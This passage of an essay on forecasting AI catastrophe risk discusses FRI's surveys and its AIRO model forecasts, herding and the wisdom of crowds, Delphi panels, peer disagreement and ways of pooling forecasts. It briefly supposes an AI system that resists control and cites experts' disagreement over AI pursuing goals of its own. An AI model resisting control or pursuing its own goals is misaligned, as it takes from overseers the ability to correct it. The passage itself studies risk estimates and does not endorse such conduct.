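These studies do not document whether any of the skeptics revised their forecasts. The forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues published end in spring 2023. Wave 9 closed in June 2026, a month before the first reports about Hugging Face, and FRI planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI. Some individuals have spoken publicly since. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but this estimate is from a single date and may not be a change.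 The most direct test would be to ask the 22 participants from 2023 for new forecasts, since they have already said what would change their minds and by how much.

Predictions about biology can be compared more closely with events. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Neither group expected these abilities before 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that AI already had some of them.

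By their own reasoning, those experts should now put the risk above 0.3%, though not necessarily as high as 1.5%, because only some of the abilities have arrived. They also thought that safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back close to its original level. If FRI asked them again and they still said 0.3%, it would need to know whether they were counting on new safeguards or had failed to update as their own forecasts implied.

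### Smaller losses that people can check

FRI has also looked for questions that can resolve without a catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about AI risk, chosen for how much the answers would change people's views. Another approach is to ask about much smaller harms of the same general kind as a catastrophe.

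In wave 9, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Superforecasters thought such an event slightly more likely than experts did, but their probability of a catastrophe by the same date was less than half that of experts.

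Such an event would probably do little to close the gap. Anything that killed a tenth of humanity would also meet the lower threshold, so dividing the median forecast for catastrophe by the median for the lower threshold gives a rough chance of catastrophe if some such event happens by 2050. That chance is 0.88/70, or about 1.3%, for superforecasters and 2/62, or about 3.2%, for experts. Learning only that such an event will happen would therefore raise both groups' estimates by roughly half. The details could matter more, since an AI system that resisted control would be more alarming than a software fault that crashed a train.

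Surveys can differ widely in what they count as a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from 18 of 24 AI risks. According to Axios, the 272 experts were judging the years 2025 to 2030. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but the MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. The gap between the two results therefore doesn't show that MIT's experts were more than thirty times as worried as LEAP's.

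In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects weekly forecasts from four leading AI models and reports the median. It treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in economic damage. Either 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would settle LEAP's question, but at AIRO's rate $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths. AIRO adds up harm across incidents, so many small losses could meet a threshold without any single large disaster.

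The models' first published forecasts were higher than those of LEAP's experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a fivefold difference, while LEAP's experts and superforecasters differed about twofold. Two weeks later, Harford gave the 2050 figure as below 5%. If that figure came from a new run and was not a mistake, the weekly forecasts may be rather unstable.

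The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) started too late to show how its models' forecasts changed after the Hugging Face incident, but it could show this for the next incident. It would not show how people react. The models are also not independent judges of the human dispute, because they can easily find the medians that FRI has published. *AIRO* explains that each model searches the web and chooses its own sources.

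AIRO also asks the models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed its own 75th-percentile forecast for an index of AI capabilities six months ahead, its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. These conditional forecasts deserve less trust than the others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. FRI staff thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and were preparing a new test to measure the difference.

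## Is staying put a failure or a protection against herding?

People who forecast in groups can change their estimates too readily as well as too little. Herding means moving toward other people's estimates without learning anything that justifies the move, and it can produce agreement without improving accuracy. If herding was the main danger in FRI's exchanges, the participants who kept their estimates may have helped anyone who uses the forecasts.

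### Why an average gains from disagreement

Suppose two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 30. One says 10 and the other says 40, so their average is 25. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

The variance is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their own average. Here the two people miss by 20 and 10, so their average squared error is (400 + 100)/2 = 250. Each forecast is 15 away from the average, so the variance is 225. The difference, 25, is the squared error of the average forecast, which misses by 5. The identity holds because each person's error is the signed distance from their forecast to the average plus the signed distance from the average to the truth. The first distances sum to zero across the group, so the cross term is zero when the errors are squared and averaged.

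As the table shows, convergence changes the individual errors as well as the variance, so it does not always reduce accuracy.

| What the two people do | Forecasts | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their forecasts | 10, 40 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Both move to the average | 25, 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Both adopt the worse forecast | 10, 10 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
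| Both adopt the better forecast | 40, 40 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only the worse forecaster moves to the average | 25, 40 | 62.5 | 56.25 | 6.25 |

Moving to the average makes both people more accurate and doesn't make the group less accurate. If both adopt the worse forecast, the group's squared error rises from 25 to 400. Adopting the better forecast also raises it, because the truth was between the two. The group does best when only the less accurate person moves, so the value of staying put depends on who stays.

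For extinction, the benefit of averaging is smaller than in this example. The outcome counts as either 0% or 100%, so two forecasts can never fall on opposite sides of it. If there is no existential catastrophe by 2100, the skeptics' 0.12% will be closer than any average of the two groups' forecasts, and if there is one, the concerned group's 20% will be. Averages beat good forecasters over many questions because different people are right on different questions, but on a single question an average only protects the user from having picked the wrong side.

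The XPT's participants also didn't need to stick to their initial forecasts to preserve independent opinions. They made their first-stage forecasts alone, so anyone who wanted an average of independent opinions could have used those, however much the participants updated afterwards.

### When talking helps and when it hurts

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on the dangers of social influence. In it, 144 participants answered factual questions, and some could revise their answers after seeing either the average of the others' answers or all of them. The answers became less diverse, but the group's error didn't shrink. Participants also grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

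Lorenz and his colleagues also describe how convergence can mislead outsiders who consult such a group. If the forecasters at 10 and 40 each move four-fifths of the way to their average, they end up at 22 and 28. The average is still 25, but an outsider now sees two people who nearly agree, and the true value of 30 lies outside their range. Had the XPT's two groups converged in this way, a policymaker might have taken the narrow range as a sign that somebody had found out how large the risk was.

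Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that social influence improved a group's estimates in decentralised networks, where everyone had an equal voice, and made them worse in centralised ones, where one person had much more influence than the others. They randomly assigned participants to one of these networks or to a control group and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. The improvement in decentralised networks makes sense if the people who are furthest off revise the most, as in the last row of the table.

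These results conflict less than they seem to. Lorenz and his colleagues found no improvement, but their sample was fairly small and they could have missed a modest one. The shape of the network can't be the whole explanation, because their participants also had no leader. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that groups did better with an equal say for everyone when the first estimates were roughly symmetrical, but with more influence for some people when most estimates were low and a few were very high.

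Suppose a jar holds 120 sweets. Nine people guess 100 and one guesses 1,100, so the average is 200. If one person, chosen at random, gets half of the total influence and the plain average gets the other half, there is a 90% chance that the person guessed 100 and the group's estimate improves to 150. Otherwise it becomes 650. Almaatouq and colleagues count how often the group gets closer to the truth, and by that measure a dominant voice helps here. But it raises the expected squared error from 6,400 to 28,900. They acknowledge that the choice of measure matters.

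Extinction forecasts given as percentages have the same lopsided shape, with many answers near zero and a few very high ones. But FRI reports medians, which a few extreme answers can't raise, so its groups had little to gain from a dominant member.

*Large-Scale Experiment on the Importance of Social Learning and Unimodality* (2017) reports that showing people a chart of their peers' predictions can help, but that the benefit depends strongly on whether the chart has one clear peak. A chart of the 2023 participants' forecasts would have had two peaks, one below 1% and one in the tens of percent. It would not have helped participants choose between the two camps, which they already knew existed.

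The strongest evidence in favour of talking comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that produced the first superforecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that forecasters in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency were more accurate when they worked in teams. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which Tetlock co-wrote, also lists teamwork among the predictors of accuracy, based on more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events.

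These teams had two advantages over the participants in the laboratory experiments. They exchanged facts and reasons, whereas Lorenz's and Becker's participants saw only numbers. A teammate who shares this morning's news from Ukraine gives the others a reason to change their forecasts that a bare "40%" does not. The teams' questions also resolved within the two years of the tournament, so members could learn whose advice was worth following.

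FRI's participants exchanged reasons at great length, but they had no outcomes from which to learn whose judgment about 2100 deserved more weight. A superforecaster who moved toward an expert couldn't find out whether they were correcting an error or copying one. This makes caution about updating understandable, but it doesn't justify ignoring the other side, because the same lack of feedback should also have made people less sure of their own numbers.

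Some researchers treat resistance to influence as a sign of knowledge. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes to improve group estimates by accounting for how much each person resists influence. This makes sense if knowledgeable people change their estimates less than others do. In 2023, both sides held to estimates more than a hundredfold apart, so at least one side did so for a reason other than knowledge.

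### Panels that see each other's answers

A Delphi process limits the pressure to agree with a prominent colleague because people answer anonymously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIT's study of 24 AI risks used this process. The study ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. In the later rounds, experts saw charts of the earlier ratings alongside other people's anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings.

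Saeri and colleagues give no figures for how far AI experts moved between rounds after seeing what their peers thought, although the data are public and others could work it out. The design also made it easy to stay put, because experts' previous answers were already filled in and a busy person could leave them as they were.

Saeri and colleagues report where the panel ended up agreeing. For the questions about which groups are vulnerable to each risk, they counted a consensus when at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most had chosen the median itself. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the method, because "extremely vulnerable" is the top of the scale. At least half the experts must choose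 the top rating for it to be the median, so these items automatically come close to meeting the second requirement.

Most of the experts thought substantial harm was likely. They disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. In Round 3's summary of comments on that risk, one camp expected it to be unlikely but rapidly catastrophic, and another found it implausible with current AI designs. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements "rather than resolves" them. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better, but FRI's 2023 project gives little reason to expect that.

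The panel can't show whether agreement would have made the experts more accurate, because its questions run to 2030. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) could measure accuracy because it had language models forecast 202 questions that had already resolved. Each model forecast alone, read the forecasts and reasoning of the two others in its group, and then forecast again. Some groups contained three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and others contained three copies of one model. Depending on the condition, the models either all had the full background information or each had a different part of it.

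The table gives the average log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the logarithmic score expressed as a penalty, so lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Alone | After reading the others | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided up | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
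| Copies of one model | Divided up | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, and groups of copies of one model got slightly worse if they changed at all. The first result is weaker than its *p*-value of 0.017 suggests, because Schneider and Schramm ran four comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would raise the value to about 0.07. The background information didn't help the models even when they forecast alone, so the experiment couldn't test whether groups benefit from pooling facts.

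Still, we would expect this pattern from the identity. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so reading each other's reasoning rarely corrects them. People who share a community and a reading list may have a milder version of this problem. If so, the XPT's more promising discussions could begin only when FRI mixed superforecasters with experts.

### How much weight an opponent deserves

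Philosophers have a related dispute about what you should believe after learning that an epistemic peer disagrees with you. An epistemic peer is someone who has the same evidence as you and is as likely to judge it correctly.

In 2007, David Christensen used the example of a restaurant bill to defend moving toward a peer's view. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out everyone's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Before checking, neither has a good reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident. The same year, Adam Elga argued that favouring your own view leads to an absurd result. If you and a peer disagreed on a long series of questions, and you were entitled to conclude each time that you were probably right, you would eventually conclude that you were the better judge without ever learning the answers.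 Your only evidence would be that the other person kept disagreeing with you.

Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% risk, and one person reads it correctly while the other misreads it and says 20%. If both must move to the midpoint, the person who made no mistake ends up at 11%. Or suppose both misread it and say 20% and 30%. Moving to the midpoint takes them to 25%, which is no more reasonable than where they began. In Kelly's view, a peer's opinion is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, and someone who judged the original evidence correctly may sometimes stay close to their first answer.

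Christensen's side can reply that people usually feel equally sure whether they have judged correctly or made a mistake, so advice to hold firm if you are right is hard to follow. Kelly can accept this and still say that reasoning well differs from reasoning badly, even when the reasoner can't tell the difference.

On Kelly's view, people can hold firm if they have read the evidence correctly, but this may not justify both groups of participants in 2023. The same evidence can't support both 0.12% and 20% unless people can reasonably start from different priors. Anyone who thinks they can't has to say that at least one of the groups should have moved a long way.

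All of this assumes that superforecasters and experts were peers. Their similar accuracy on the XPT's short-range questions and the evidence they shared in 2023 suggest that they were. But experts knew more about AI, and superforecasters had more practice at putting numbers on uncertain events.

Elga allows an exception to giving peers equal weight, and it fits FRI's participants well. He imagines two friends who disagree about abortion and also about many connected moral and factual questions. Each can reasonably think the other is wrong about those questions too, so neither has to treat the other as a peer on abortion. The skeptics and the concerned group likewise disagreed about whether to trust long theoretical arguments, how people respond to danger and what goals an AI system would have, so on Elga's account neither group had to give the other's view equal weight.

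This exception is too lenient on people who disagree widely, because it requires two people who differ on one point to compromise but lets two who differ on everything ignore each other. Christensen's stricter rule is that a reason to discount an opponent must be independent of the reasoning under dispute. This rules out a skeptic's claim that "they are wrong about AI, so they are poor judges of AI." It would allow the claim that "people who trust long arguments have a bad record on other subjects" if there were a record to support it, but neither FRI study collected one.

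If all the movement in the medians was deference to the other side, then in percentage points the skeptics gave the concerned group's number about 0.1% of the weight, and the concerned group gave the skeptics' number 20%. In log-odds, which is the fairer scale here, the weights were 3% and 5%. These weights overstate deference, since some people were reacting to the news. Equal weight would be 50%. Even someone who doubts that the groups were peers could find 3% or 5% very low for opponents with a similar record on questions that have resolved.

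Forecasters could avoid choosing between independence and deference by giving two numbers. The first would be the probability they reach from their own reading of the arguments, and the second would be what they believe after allowing for everyone else's opinion. Organisers could pool the first numbers without counting anybody's view twice, and compare the second numbers to see how much the two sides respect each other's opinions. A skeptic might report 0.1% and 2%. Someone who reported 0.1% twice would have to explain why they gave the other group's opinion no weight.

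### What an open gap costs the user

Someone who has to make a decision may need to combine 0.12% and 20% into a single number. The simple average is 10.1%. Another method is to average on the log-odds scale, which means taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, and the square root of their product is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%, about a sixth of the simple average.

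The simple average suits a user who thinks one of the groups has the right probability and considers each equally likely to be right. The geometric mean suits a user who thinks both groups are trying to measure the same thing and miss by similar factors in opposite directions. It also works well with Bayes' rule. If evidence doubles both groups' odds, it doubles the pooled odds too, so the user can pool the forecasts before or after the evidence arrives and get the same result. With the simple average, the order matters, since pooling first gives 18.3% and pooling afterwards gives 16.8%.

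The weakness of the geometric mean is that very small forecasts can pull it down sharply. If the skeptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the simple average would have fallen only from 10.1% to 10.0%, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.05%. At least one skeptic did say one in a million. A forecast of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other side said.

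Convergence wouldn't necessarily have spared the user this choice. If the two groups had agreed to meet halfway, they would have had to decide whether halfway meant 10.1% or 1.7%, and the user would have received one number without seeing that decision.

The choice of formula can affect whether a policy is worth funding. Suppose a government would pay $10 billion to lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, and is considering a programme that would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is worth about $10 billion if the risk is 10.1%, and $1.7 billion if it is 1.7%. If it costs $5 billion, whether the government should go ahead depends on the formula. The formula makes no difference if the programme costs $1 billion, which is less than it is worth at either estimate, or $15 billion, which is more.
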